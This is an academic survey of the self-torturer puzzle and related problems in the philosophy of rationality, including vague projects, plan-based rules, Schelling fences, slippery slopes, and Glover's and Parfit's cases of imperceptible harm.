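A man who turns the dial a thousand times without ever planning where to stop has clearly gone wrong, but it is hard to say in which week, because he had the same reason to take the money every time. Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that there need not be any such week. On their view, his conduct over nineteen years was irrational, although no single choice was. They call this "top-down irrationality" and think it can affect almost anyone with a long-term aim.

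### Writing a book one moment at a time

Their main example is a person who is writing a book. They make five claims about her:

1. Finishing the book takes a great many moments of work.
2. Whichever one of those moments she had skipped, she would still have finished.
3. On many occasions she would rather do something else, because one more moment of work is so unlikely to matter.
4. If she had done something else on all of those occasions, she would not have written the book.
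5. She would rather work at every opportunity than not write the book at all.

(They admit that the last claim is stronger than they need, since a life of writing at every opportunity might be very unpleasant.)

One Sunday afternoon, a woman is reading the newspaper on the porch. She would enjoy another article, but she goes back to work, purely because she has a book to finish. Later she realises that she could have read the article and still finished the book. If we judge that afternoon alone, she gave up a pleasure without gaining anything. Yet she is unlikely to regret it, and Tenenbaum and Raffman see nothing irrational in that.

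They call an aim like hers a vague project. Completing it takes many acts of some kind over time, but no particular one of them is necessary. A vague standard of success doesn't by itself give a project this structure. For example, someone might want to give a hair-growth product to all and only the people who are bald. Who counts as bald is vague, but the donor could conceivably make the whole gift by pressing one button.

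Having many ways to succeed is not enough either. Suppose a man wants to buy milk on his way home and will pass seven shops that sell it. He can skip any of the first six, but if he has skipped them all, he must stop at the seventh. The writer never reaches a moment like that, or if she does, she has no way of recognising it. Tenenbaum and Raffman say that her moments of work are "general means" to the book. She needs enough of them, but she can never say that the book depends on any particular one.

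Over the whole period, rationality requires her to do enough to finish an acceptable book without unduly sacrificing her other projects. At any single moment, she may work on the book even if, considering that moment alone, something else would satisfy her preferences better. She needs this permission because she would never finish if she always had to do what she preferred at the moment. But she doesn't have to work at any particular moment, because she can finish the book without working at that one.

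Many decision theorists assume that nobody can act irrationally over a period without acting irrationally at some point in it. Tenenbaum and Raffman cite Paul Weirich, who recommends swimming the English Channel only if starting, continuing from moment to moment and finishing are each the best thing to do at the time.

The permission has limits. The writer may not type a few more pages while someone she loves is trapped in a burning building. If she is on her deathbed with only a few pages written, she can no longer finish the book, so the permission does not cover spending her last hours typing.

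### A life relatively free of pain

On this account, the self-torturer has two vague projects: to live relatively free of pain, and to make enough money. Refusing a turn of the dial is a general means to a comfortable life. He must refuse at some point, but there is no particular setting at which he must do so, so he may stop even though he prefers the next setting. If comfort were his only project, he could refuse the first offer. But he would then make no money, so given his other project, he may stop only at later settings. He is rational if he stops with acceptable amounts of money and pain.

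Some pairs of projects cannot both succeed. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine Harry, who wants to make as much money as possible and to live entirely without pain. When he learns about the device, he has to revise at least one of these aims, and he may not be able to work out which by instrumental reasoning.

One objection is that Quinn gave the self-torturer preferences and said nothing about projects. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that anybody can make up a set of circular preferences. Quinn's example is puzzling only because the preferences look reasonable, and they look reasonable because most of us would not give up a relatively pain-free life for any sum. They say that anyone with that attitude already has the project of living a relatively pain-free life. This explains well why the self-torturer must not end up at setting 1000.

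The account also explains why Barry may accept his one injection. He faces a single offer rather than a series in which he has to refuse some offers, so his project of a comfortable life doesn't permit him to turn down $100,000. Tenenbaum and Raffman think he is required to take it. If scientists were running similar experiments all around his university, he would face a series of offers and could reasonably refuse.

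### The self-torturer who forgets

Tenenbaum and Raffman describe an amnesiac who believes each offer is the only one. The amnesiac turns the dial as often as the ordinary self-torturer, yet seems rational. Tenenbaum and Raffman therefore have to explain why knowing about the series should affect whether someone is rational.

The definition of a general means suggests an answer. Refusing an offer is a general means to a comfortable life only if the man knows that there will be several such offers and that he will fail if he never refuses. The amnesiac doesn't know this, so each offer looks to him like Barry's, and his projects give him no permission to turn it down. He ends up in agony after sensibly accepting a thousand offers, each of which seemed to him to be the only one.

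In a note, Tenenbaum and Raffman concede that "amnesiac" is not quite the right word, because the man must be ignorant of his future choices as well as his past ones.

A man who remembers every turn but reasonably believes each offer to be the last is in the same position as Barry. After several dozen "last" offers, however, his belief would stop being reasonable. His history matters here because it is evidence that more offers will come.

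A man who forgets the past every week but knows that the offers will continue might stop while he is still comfortable. He knows that he must stop eventually, and he can feel how much pain he is in. But he cannot compare his present setting with the one he started from. If he asks himself each week how much further it would be worth going, he may always answer "another hundred notches", until he reaches the end of the dial. Memory would help him even though he already knows what is coming, because he would know how much comfort he has given up.

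### Baking a cake with the radio on

Tenenbaum developed these ideas into a general theory in *Rational Powers in Action* (2020). Most theories of instrumental rationality start from momentary states of mind, such as preferences or decisions. Tenenbaum explains in *Precis of Rational Powers in Action* (2023) that this theory starts from actions that take time. Its central principle is that someone pursuing an end must pursue sufficient means to it, which implies that nobody should pursue incompatible ends.

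In *Rational Powers in Action III*, a blog post that summarises part of the book, Tenenbaum illustrates the theory with a baker making a cake. The baker enjoys the radio, but his mixer drowns it out, so he has to choose between listening and baking. One more millisecond of radio will never ruin the cake, and at every moment he would rather go on listening, but if he always does, there will be no cake. Tenenbaum concludes that the baker has permissions not to do what he most prefers and must use some of them. If he never uses one, he may act rationally at every moment and still act irrationally over the afternoon.

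Tenenbaum's nonsupervenience thesis is the general claim that how rational a person is over a period does not depend only on how rational he is at each moment in it. His theory supports satisficing, which means settling for something good enough, for an unusual reason. He argues that even an unlimited mind could not find the best combination of baking and listening to the radio, because another millisecond of radio would always improve it. People more often defend satisficing as a way for limited minds to save effort. The theory also makes plans of the kind that Quinn and Bratman relied on largely unnecessary, because someone who is already baking a cake has reason not to let the eggs spoil, whether or not he has decided when to turn the radio off.

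Andreou (2023), in *Instrumental rationality and proceeding acceptably over time*, accepts the nonsupervenience thesis but doubts that anyone can be irrational over a period while being rational at every moment of it. She distinguishes between what someone completes in a moment and what they are in the middle of doing. A cook who has just turned on the oven is making a cake, even if she then burns down the kitchen and never finishes it. Similarly, a would-be author who opens another web page may be frittering away her life, even if a brush with death will soon transform her. Although opening the page is not irrational in itself, she is then already frittering away her life, which is irrational if she wants to write a book.

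This is a persuasive description of someone with a settled habit of putting things off, but it is harder to apply to the self-torturer's early steps. When he moves from setting 40 to 41, he may be on his way to a sensible stopping point or to 1000. Which it is depends on his dispositions, and he may not know them himself.

### The radiation leak

White agrees that the self-torturer's failure concerns the whole series of choices, but thinks that Tenenbaum and Raffman don't explain the permission to refuse. Suppose you are in your office, working on an article, when a nearby nuclear power plant starts to leak radiation. The authorities recommend leaving for a few weeks. The deadline is a long way off and you could easily write at home, whereas staying is likely to shorten your life considerably. Typing in the office is a general means to finishing the article, but staying would be absurd.

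Tenenbaum and Raffman can treat this as another exception, like the burning building. White objects that they do not say what makes something an exception. A natural principle would be that you should choose an option that would substantially advance an important project if neither taking nor forgoing the alternative would make an appreciable difference to any project. This explains why you should leave the office. But at each setting, the money advances one of the self-torturer's projects, and refusing it makes no appreciable difference to his comfort, so the principle seems to require him to continue all the way to 1000.

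Tenenbaum and Raffman could reply that $10,000 is not a substantial gain for a man who already has $3 million. That would help with Quinn's fixed payments but not with payments large enough to matter to someone that rich, so they need some other difference between the dial and the leak.

Portmore similarly objects that they describe which series of actions are permissible over many weeks, but not whether the man may turn the dial this week. They would answer that there is nothing more to find out, since in their view knowing when to stop just means using one of the permissions without breaking a requirement. This fairly describes someone who puts down the newspaper in good time, but it doesn't explain why she may work on her book that Sunday but not during a radiation leak.

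### Judging each setting by the one before it

White thinks that the self-torturer makes the same mistake every week. He could compare the setting he is considering with any lower one and ask whether the extra pain is worth the extra money, but he only ever compares it with the setting just below. When he is considering 400, he asks whether one tiny increase from 399 is worth $10,000, but never whether all the added pain since 0 is worth $4 million. His baseline, the setting he compares against, moves up with each step he takes.

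Making a plan at the start avoids this mistake, because the man has to compare distant settings to choose where to stop. White proposes keeping these comparisons without requiring a plan. The man may turn the dial only if the turn could have been a step in a plan he could reasonably have adopted at the start, whether or not he adopted one.

White states this as a general rule, the Hypothetical-Plan Rule. A person should not do something if all of the following are true:

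- At some earlier time, she could be confident enough about her future circumstances and opportunities to plan what she would do now.
- Some of the plans she could have made then would have been unreasonable, given the alternatives.
- She knows both of these things, or ought to.
- Among the plans she can still carry out, every plan that includes the act would have been unreasonable to adopt, and at least one plan that excludes it would have been reasonable.
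- Nothing relevant has changed in a way that she could not reasonably have foreseen.

If the rule gives conflicting answers for different periods, the longest period takes priority.

The man with the 300-notch preferences could reasonably have planned to go as far as 299, by the method that White borrows from Carlson. At 298, another turn fits that plan, so he may make it. At 299, any plan that includes another turn would take him too far, and he can still carry out the plan to stop. He should therefore stop, even if he had never thought about it before.

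So White, unlike Tenenbaum and Raffman, can name the week when this man first goes wrong. The turn from 299 to 300 is a mistake because of the alternatives he had, not because of anything special about setting 300. White points out that if a man's only choices were 799 and 800, taking 800 would be sensible. The rule also excuses the amnesiac, who could not have planned for offers he had no reason to expect.

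### Why an abandoned alternative should still matter

Under the rule, the man at 299 must take setting 0 into account, although he can never go back there. This looks like the mistake of sitting through a bad film because the ticket was expensive. White replies that the rule usually agrees with ordinary forward-looking reasoning. If you are deciding whether to make coffee or walk the dog first, you have the same reasons this morning as you would have had if you had planned it last night. The rule also doesn't support putting more money into a failed venture, since nobody would reasonably have planned to do that.

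White's example of a case in which they disagree is a promise to buy milk on the way home. If the nearby shop happened to close early, you would not have to go out of your way to find another. But suppose you go for a beer with friends and the shop closes in the meantime. You did nothing wrong by going to the pub, but you must now walk to the late-night shop, because planning to go to the pub and then come home without milk would never have been acceptable.

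White explains this by saying that you have to answer for the whole sequence of choices, and so does the self-torturer. He knew at the start that some ways of proceeding would be crazy, so when he moves from 399 to 400, we can hold him responsible for going from 0 to 400. He cannot defend that whole move if he prefers being at 0 to being at 400.

The example is convincing about promises, but perhaps only because somebody else is waiting for the milk. The self-torturer has made no promise to anyone. Portmore imagines him at 900, not caring whether the next turn would have belonged to a reasonable plan. If rationality consists only in serving his preferences, as Quinn assumed, why should the plan matter to his choice? White can answer that the rule is based on the man's own preferences, including his preference for 0 over 900. But the man can no longer act on that preference, and White still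 has to explain why it should outweigh one that he can act on.

### When the rule runs out

Two of White's conditions limit the rule to cases the person could have planned for. You could not have made a detailed plan last week for answering today's email, so the rule doesn't apply to how long you should spend on it. As under Quinn's principle, the self-torturer may also reconsider if he learns something he could not have foreseen.

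The rule also assumes that he can still carry out a reasonable plan. White discusses a person who will receive a large reward if she does a boring, pointless task on both Saturday and Sunday. The only reasonable plan on Friday was to do it on both days, but she fails to do it on Saturday. No reasonable plan is left, so White compares the unreasonable ones. Planning on Friday to do the task only on Sunday would have been sillier than planning not to do it at all, so she should skip it on Sunday.

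This remedy does not always work for the self-torturer. White admits it is unclear whether planning to stop at 998 would have been more or less unreasonable than planning to stop at 999, and says that in such cases the original plans are no longer relevant.

The same difficulty can arise much lower on the dial. Suppose the man goes one notch too far, to 300. Stopping there would clearly have been a less foolish plan than going to 1000, but he may be unable to say whether it would have been less foolish than stopping at 301. If so, the rule does not forbid the next turn, and it may not forbid the one after that. White leaves open whether the rule can be applied again from a later starting point. But if the man starts again at 300 with the same preferences, he may go on to 599. He would have been better off with a simple instruction to stop at once.

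### Why the better setting may not be the one to choose

Portmore holds that people can't be required to do what they could do only by responding badly to their reasons. On his account, the self-torturer's resolutions determine which turns of the dial he could make only in that way.

In Portmore's example, a man named Quintin has resolved to stop at 50 and has now reached it. He could still get to 51 in two ways. He might knock the dial by accident, but that isn't under his control, so it cannot be what he ought to do. Or he might change his mind because he wants another $10,000, which is the temptation he made his resolution to resist. Portmore argues, following the philosopher Richard Holton, that giving in now would be irrational unless Quintin was wrong to make the resolution or something relevant has changed.

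So far this applies only to people who have made resolutions. To cover the rest, Portmore says that the man must make a resolution before he risks going past every setting that he prefers to both 0 and 1000. He has to choose one of those settings and resolve to stop there. If he fails to do this, he ought not to turn the dial again. The man who drifted up to 1000 without a plan therefore went wrong every week after the point when he should have made a resolution. Someone who starts with only a vague intention to stop, and does stop in time, didn't need to make one.

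Portmore's solution has two odd consequences. First, Portmore accepts that Quintin should take a pill that would cause him to turn the dial once more, because he would be better off at 51. Quintin ought to cause himself to act irrationally, though he ought not to simply act that way. Second, a man who stops at a comfortable setting without having resolved to has broken no resolution and missed no deadline for making one, so by Portmore's conditions he ought to have gone on. Portmore might reply that deciding to stop is itself a resolution, but then a man can give himself a decisive reason to stop at any comfortable setting just by deciding to.

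### Great, good and terrible

Andreou looks for the missing reason in judgements that sort options into categories such as "great", "satisfactory" and "terrible". A preference compares options with each other, but people can put an option in a category without asking which of two is better. These judgements vary with people's tastes, as preferences do. One person may think that eating some pickled tomatoes would be great, and another that it would be terrible.

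The man always prefers some other setting, but that setting need not be in a better category. There may be only a few categories, with the low settings satisfactory, some of the middle ones great, and the highest ones terrible. Andreou proposes that when every option is worse than some other, an acceptable option must fall squarely within the highest category available. The man should therefore stop somewhere in the great range, even though he will then prefer the next setting.

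Andreou's standard is stricter than Tenenbaum's, which requires only a good enough result. Suppose the man finds setting 0 satisfactory but would find setting 20 great. Andreou thinks it would be irrational for him to stay at 0, but that if all his options were bad or terrible, a bad one would be acceptable.

The proposal also fits the judgement that Barry may take his injection. He has only two options, and he would rather have the money than avoid a difference he cannot feel. That preference is enough for him to choose without using the categories. The self-torturer needs the categories because his preferences alone cannot determine where he should stop.

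Budolfson replies on behalf of orthodox theorists that they can explain these categories too. If one setting is best, the settings around it will be great and those further away will be worse. Andreou's categories would then follow from an ordinary ranking, and we would not need a separate principle to explain why they matter. But this reply assumes that the man's preferences fit an ordinary ranking, which Andreou denies.

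Budolfson also doubts that the man could recognise the great range when he reached it. He might stop too early, before he has good evidence that he is in it. Budolfson advises him to keep going until he can tell that he has passed the best setting, and then stop. Because the dial never turns back, this is safe only if things get worse slowly enough for him to notice in time.

### Four verdicts on the next turn

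To compare the four solutions, suppose that the man is at 300, has $3 million, and thinks that 300 and 301 are both great, 700 is bad and 1000 is terrible. He should have planned to stop at 300, as in White's earlier illustration with every fiftieth setting. The table also shows what follows if he has foolishly gone on to 700 without making a resolution.

| | At 300, with no resolution | At 300, having resolved to stop there | At 700 |
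|---|---|---|---|
| Tenenbaum and Raffman | He may stop or go on | He may stop or go on | He may refuse only if he has some further project, such as avoiding agony |
| White | He should stop | He should stop | The rule may not settle whether he can take one more turn |
| Portmore | He should go on, unless he now needs to resolve to stop | He should stop | He should not go on |
| Andreou | He may stop or go on | He may stop or go on | He should stop before bad becomes terrible |

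At setting 300, Tenenbaum and Raffman's answer and Andreou's seem the most natural. A man who stops at 301 has an acceptable life and a little more money, and it would be harsh to call him irrational. White can criticise him only by relying on a series of settings fifty notches apart, and Portmore can do so only if the man had made a resolution.

At setting 700, Andreou's answer is the most helpful. She can tell the man to stop because his life is bad now and will be terrible if he goes on. Tenenbaum and Raffman would have to add another project, since he can no longer have a life relatively free of pain. White's rule may give no guidance about the next turn, and Portmore would have him stop because of a resolution he should have made years earlier.

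## Is it reasonable to stop at a line that has nothing special about it?

Several of the proposed solutions let the self-torturer stop anywhere within a range of settings, but he still has to pick one. Suppose he stops at 250, with $2.5 million. A friend asks why he didn't go on to 251, which would have felt the same and paid another $10,000. He can explain why he had to stop before the pain got much worse, but there is nothing special about the pain at 250, and his friend could have asked the same question if he had stopped at 251.

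The friend's question is a good objection only if the man needed a reason to stop at exactly 250. Perhaps he needed only a reason to draw a line somewhere near there.

### Picking a setting

People often take one option without having any reason to prefer it to the others. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this "picking" in a 1977 paper. In *Picking vs. Choosing*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein contrasts it with choosing, where people's preferences determine what they take. In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of a bowl of identical candies. You may take only one, and you would rather have one than none. You have a reason to take a candy, and it would be silly to go without just because you have no reason to take any particular one.

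Peter Stone, in *The Concept of Picking*, argues that picking and choosing require different kinds of justification. This seems right when you take a candy from a bowl. You can justify taking one, but nobody would ask you to justify taking that particular one rather than another.

But if somebody taped a $10 note to one of the identical candies, you would have a reason to take that one. The choice between neighbouring settings is similar. On Quinn's description, the man prefers setting 251 to setting 250 for the money, so he isn't picking in Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's sense.

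Elson can avoid this problem, because within his borderline range the man has no clear preference for another turn. If the man has definite preferences but cannot discover them, he is acting under ignorance. If his preferences are indeterminate, no setting in the range is definitely better than any other, but every setting outside it is definitely worse than some setting inside. Elson concludes that the man should stop within the range, because leaving it indeterminate whether he has done as well as he could is better than definitely having done worse. He should just pick a setting there, or he would be like Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equally good piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

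Elson admits that this principle has exceptions. If it is indeterminate whether one option is worth 100 units or 10, and another is definitely worth 80, you should take the 80. He doubts that this problem arises with the dial, which is plausible if the borderline range covers only a few settings. But suppose the range runs from 200 to 600. A man who stops at 600 accepts four hundred more increases in pain than a man who stops at 200, and he can never undo them, whereas the man at 200 can still turn the dial up next week. So the self-torturer has some reason to stop near the bottom of a wide range, though not at any exact setting.

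Anyone who accepts Quinn's description needs another defence of stopping at 250. At some point the man has to disregard his preference for the next setting, and 250 is as good a place to do so as any nearby.

### What an exact line adds

A man who plans to stop "before it gets bad" never comes to a turn that clearly goes against his plan. If he sets a rule to stop at 250, the turn to 251 clearly breaks it. That turn hurts no more than the one before, but he and anyone else who knows his rule can notice that he is breaking it.

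An exact line therefore protects him from what Ullmann-Margalit calls drifting. People drift when they make a series of decisions without realising that any of them is a big one, and see only later that together the decisions shaped their lives. She cites the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who describe people getting locked into careers and marriages in this way and report a study of lawbreakers who never decided to pursue a life of crime. A line makes one of the small decisions a big one, because the person has to decide whether to give up the line.

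A line can also make it safe to start. The American law professor Eugene Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, describes voters who like a modest restriction on some right but oppose it because they fear it will lead to a much broader one. He suggests that constitutional limits can let these voters accept the modest restriction, if they trust the courts to block the broad one. Similarly, a self-torturer who doubted he could ever stop would be wise to refuse the first turn, but if he could rely on stopping at 250, he could earn $2.5 million.

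### Harmless steps on the wrong side of the line

An exact line forbids some harmless steps and allows some harmful ones. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer thinks all rules do this (*Rules and the Rule of Law*, 1991). A minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to keep irresponsible people from driving, but it excludes some responsible fifteen-year-olds and admits some reckless adults.

A speed limit of 55 miles an hour works the same way. A careful driver doing 58 on an empty road in good weather breaks the law, and someone doing 54 in thick fog does not. In Schauer's example, a police officer who enforces the limit may measure a car's speed, but she may not decide which speeds are unlawful or when to excuse a driver. If her instructions were to "ensure safe driving", she could stop the driver in the fog and ignore the other one, but drivers would have to guess what she considered safe.

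If the self-torturer's best setting is 260, a line at 250 stops him ten turns too early. If it is 240, the line allows ten turns he should have refused. He might try to avoid these errors by treating the line as a rule of thumb and crossing it whenever that would do no harm. Schauer calls this particularistic decision-making. It may suit the driver on the empty road, but it makes the self-torturer's line useless. He drew the line to keep himself out of serious pain, and no single turn takes him from comfort to serious pain. If he may cross at 250 because the next turn is nearly harmless, he may take the turn after that for the same reason.

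Schauer also describes a compromise, in which people make the best decision in each case but count the value of having a rule among their reasons. At 250, the man would ask how much one more turn would weaken his commitment to the line. If a single breach would make him stop keeping to any line, he has a strong reason to stop turning the dial. But if each breach would weaken his resolve only slightly, he faces the same puzzle again, with tiny amounts of damage to the rule in place of tiny amounts of pain.

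Schauer is interested in rules mainly as ways of allocating power, and he points out that authority looks different to those who impose it than to those subject to it. The self-torturer is in both positions. At setting 0, he wants his later self to treat the line as binding, but at 250 he sees that his earlier self is keeping him from $10,000.

### Why one step can lead to another

It may be reasonable to refuse a good first step for fear of a bad later one, even if people can draw a line wherever they like. Hugh LaFollette notes in *Living on a Slippery Slope* that people may go past a good place to draw the line for psychological, social or political reasons. Volokh therefore asks whether other voters, judges and legislators are likely to draw the line there, and not just whether they could. He also passes on an opposing remark, supposedly by the English legal historian Frederic William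 Maitland, that we should not avoid a sound decision today for fear of having to draw a sound distinction tomorrow.

Volokh calls it a slippery slope when a first decision that you might like makes it materially more likely that other people will later make a decision that you oppose. This can happen because each change is too small to get much attention. Most voters have never thought about rare .50-calibre rifles and won't spend an evening studying a proposal to ban them, so a series of such bans could pass even though voters would have rejected them as a package. Volokh stresses that none of these changes has to persuade anybody to support the next one.

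This kind of slope most resembles Quinn's dial, especially if the self-torturer takes each turn because he ignores small differences in pain, as Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest.

A first step can also change the conditions under which people decide whether to take the next. Volokh's main example is a law requiring gun owners to register their guns. Once the government knows who has guns, confiscating them becomes cheaper. Voters who know little about the subject may also take the law as evidence that gun ownership is a privilege rather than a right.

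A step can even change the outcome of a vote without changing anybody's mind. In Volokh's illustration, half of the voters own guns and 20% of these owners support a handgun ban, while 75% of the other half support it. The ban has 47.5% support and fails. The legislature then requires new buyers to take a costly safety course, and over the years the share of gun owners falls to 40%. Support for the ban is now

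0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 75% = 53%,

so it passes, although each group is as divided as before.

### Gandhi and the murder pills

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagines a case in which each step changes the person who decides whether to take the next one. Someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would make him 1% less reluctant to murder. He would still be very peaceful, and he could give the money to charity, so he accepts. He then gets the same offer again and again.

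Gandhi might be willing to take five pills, but no more, because he is confident that he would still be a pacifist at 95% of his original reluctance to kill. But 95%-Gandhi decides about the sixth pill, and he cares slightly less about pacifism. If each Gandhi is willing to become up to 5% more murderous than he already is, 95%-Gandhi will aim for 90%, 90%-Gandhi for 85%, and so on until he is killing people.

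Like the self-torturer, Gandhi takes a series of small, well-paid steps to a result he would have rejected at the start. But the self-torturer's preferences never change, so at setting 1000 he can criticise his choices by the standards he had all along. After a hundred pills, Gandhi has no wish to go back, though his earlier self would be horrified.

Gandhi's preferences also don't need to be circular. He can rank every level of reluctance consistently at each stage, but his ranking changes with each pill. Orthodox theorists therefore cannot solve the problem by telling him to make his preferences transitive. Bratman's appeal to regret doesn't help much either. If Gandhi breaks his resolution to stop at 95%, he will probably be glad he did, because the sixth pill makes him care even less about what he has lost.

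Backward reasoning could stop the slide if every Gandhi can predict what the later ones will do. Suppose each will accept a final level up to five points below his own, and takes as much money as he can within that limit. Anyone at 5% or below will go all the way to 0%. At 6%, Gandhi refuses the next pill, because it would lead him to 0%, six points down. By the same reasoning he would stop at 12%, 18% and so on up to 96%, so the original Gandhi takes four pills. But if 96%-Gandhi wrongly thinks he can take just one more pill and stop, he will take it and the slide will continue.

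Alexander's own solution is a "Schelling fence". He describes a Schelling point, a term from the economist Thomas Schelling, as an arbitrary point that takes on special value as a dividing line. The original Gandhi could swear an oath to take only five pills. If he didn't trust himself to keep it, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he took a sixth.

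The friend is a better safeguard than the oath if the pills also weaken Gandhi's respect for oaths. The friend's threat works as long as 95%-Gandhi still values his possessions more than another $1 million. To keep him at the fence, the original Gandhi has to rely on something the pills don't change.

Ullmann-Margalit raises a similar difficulty about large decisions that transform people's beliefs and desires, such as emigrating to build a new society. People must judge the new life by their present standards, although the decision will replace those standards. She suggests that they can sometimes make such a decision more manageable by breaking it into smaller, reversible steps, as when a couple live together before they marry. This is good advice when people can still turn back and would want to if things went badly. It would not help Gandhi, because the pills make him less likely to want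 to turn back.

### When a line holds

Alexander also applies the idea to an evening when he is playing the computer game *Civilization* and wants to be in bed by midnight. At midnight he would much rather play for another ten minutes, which would hardly affect his sleep. At 12:10 he feels the same, and he is still playing at sunrise. He attributes this to hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give the next few minutes far more weight than any later time.

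His remedy is to decide early in the evening to stop at midnight. When midnight comes, he can then compare going to bed with "probably playing all night" rather than with playing until 12:10. This is Bratman's argument for keeping a plan. It is more convincing here than in the case of Quinn's dial, because a man who has often played until dawn has plenty of evidence that he won't stop at 12:10.

Midnight is also a good line because it is conspicuous. Once it has passed, Alexander might have to settle for 12:10, though he thinks it may be easier to stop at the end of a turn in the game. Likewise, 250 is a better line for the self-torturer than 247, even if life is equally good at both settings, because he is more likely to remember a round number. This gives him a partial answer to his friend, as does the fact that if he moves the line to 251, he will find it harder to explain why he shouldn't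 move it to 252.

Because 300 is also a round number, a man who has reached 250 can easily persuade himself that 300 was the natural stopping point all along. He therefore needs to choose between them before he reaches 250. The timing matters even more in Gandhi's case, because the later he sets the fence, the worse the place he will choose for it.

It also helps if moving the line takes effort. In a 1985 article on slippery slopes that Volokh quotes, Schauer compares people who draw lines to guard against their own weaker moments to people trying to give up smoking who keep no cigarettes in the house. They can still smoke, but they have to go out and buy a packet first.

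People can sometimes move a line and then hold it at its new place. Alexander notes that parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years, and he thinks tradition may have turned this exception to free speech into a new Schelling point. So breaching one line doesn't prove that the next will fail, though a person who has just made an exception for himself has no tradition to support the new line.

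The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested personal limits in a randomised experiment on social media, reported in *Digital Addiction* (2021). The experiment had 1,933 participants, according to the Hamilton Project's summary in *Digital addiction* (2026). Some of them could set a daily time limit for each app on their phones, which they usually could not override immediately. Allcott and colleagues found that access to these limits substantially reduced use, which suggests that people had been using the apps more than they wanted to.

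These limits had all the features that should help a line to hold, since participants chose them beforehand, could not miss them, and had trouble getting around them. The experiment supports limits with some enforcement behind them, but it doesn't show that a private resolution to stop at midnight would work as well.

Another part of the experiment suggests that social media use is a little like Gandhi's pills. For three weeks, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. These participants kept using social media less after the payments ended, which suggests that using it now makes people want to use it more later. The researchers also found evidence that people largely overlook this effect and are only partly aware of their problems with self-control. Someone who doesn't expect to want more later has little reason to set a limit.

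## What does each of a thousand harmless torturers do wrong?

The self-torturer can decide to stop at 250 because he alone controls the dial. Suppose instead that a thousand strangers each turn his dial by one notch. If one of them refused, the other 999 would carry on and the man would feel no better. Each stranger can therefore say that his own turn did no harm. Together they have plainly done something terrible by torturing the man, but it is hard to say what each of them did wrong.

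### One bean from every plate

Jonathan Glover discussed this kind of excuse in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (Polish translation: *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, 2003). A hundred armed bandits descend on a village where a hundred unarmed villagers are having lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's meal. A week later they plan another raid, but they have begun to feel guilty. One of them points out that each plate holds 100 beans, and that nobody can notice the loss of pleasure from a single missing bean. So each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The bandits eat as much as before and the villagers again lose all their beans, but the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013).

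Glover thinks the bandits have confused two kinds of threshold. An election has an absolute threshold. If one candidate has 1,000 votes, the other loses with 999 and wins with 1,001, and a vote that doesn't change who wins makes no difference. A discrimination threshold is only a limit on what people can notice. Someone who runs a heater during a power shortage may leave the whole community without electricity for an extra hundredth of a second. Nobody notices the loss, but it is real and grows as more people do the same.

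Glover's principle of divisibility is that when harm is a matter of degree, we should count an act whose effect is too small to notice as a fraction of a noticeable harm, not as zero. If it takes a hundred such acts to make a noticeable difference, each does a hundredth of the harm. A bandit who takes a hundredth of a lunch from each of a hundred people therefore does as much harm as one who takes a whole lunch from one person.

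Glover hesitates over cases where the total effect never becomes noticeable. He is inclined to say that a person who ignores the appeal to save electricity does no harm if everyone else in the country follows it. He is willing to accept that this makes the harm of an act depend on what other people do.

### One switch or a thousand

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) used the same idea in a more disturbing pair of cases. In the Bad Old Days, a thousand torturers have one victim each. The victims start the day in mild pain. Each torturer turns his victim's switch a thousand times, and although no single turn makes a noticeable difference, the victim ends up in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. Every switch still turns a thousand times and the victims suffer just as much, but none of these Harmless Torturers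 makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

A torturer in the Bad Old Days is in some ways like the self-torturer. He controls a whole series of turns, so we can blame him for the series even if we cannot find fault with any one turn. A Harmless Torturer controls no such series, so if he plans carefully or resolves to stop early, he restrains only himself.

Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, makes a similar point about carbon emissions. A short Sunday drive may do no detectable harm, but we can criticise a year of the driver's journeys taken together. Spiekermann cites John Broome's estimate that one person's lifetime emissions in a developed country typically destroy more than six months of healthy human life. But a torturer who presses his button only once has no larger pattern of conduct for us to criticise.

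Parfit's victims also differ from the self-torturer in getting nothing for their pain. The self-torturer prefers each next setting because it comes with $10,000. The victims have no reason to want any of the turns, so their preferences need not be circular. We therefore have to explain only why it is wrong to take part, not how a thousand good bargains could add up to a bad one.

The same difficulty arises when people could help. In Parfit's Drops of Water, a thousand wounded men lie in the desert, intensely thirsty, and a thousand other people each have a pint of water. They can pour their pints into a cart that will take the water to the men, who will share it equally. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint. Parfit supposes that a hundred people have already contributed, and that a man who will drink at least a tenth of a pint cannot notice another thousandth. The remaining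 nine hundred should obviously pour in their water too, yet each could say that his pint would make no difference.

### Five mistakes in moral mathematics

Parfit blames such excuses on mistakes about how to count the effects of what people do. He lists five.

One mistake is to credit each person with an equal share of what a group achieves. Suppose four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. If I join them as a fifth, my share by that count is twenty lives, so joining seems better than saving ten people elsewhere on my own. But the other four would have saved the miners without me, so if I join, ten people die needlessly. Parfit says I should compare what happens if I join with what happens if I don't.

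That comparison causes trouble when two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him. If either had not fired, the man would still have died, so neither act made things worse. Parfit thinks it is a mistake to conclude that neither gunman acted wrongly. He says an act that harms nobody may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

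People also go wrong by ignoring tiny chances of large effects. Parfit considers a voter with a one in 100 million chance of deciding an American presidential election, in a country of 200 million people. The expected benefit of voting for the better candidate is 200 million divided by 100 million, or twice, the average benefit to each American of that candidate winning. That may well justify the effort of voting. Kagan (2011) uses expected harm to answer a wider range of "no difference" excuses, though the philosopher Julia Nefsky disputes his argument.

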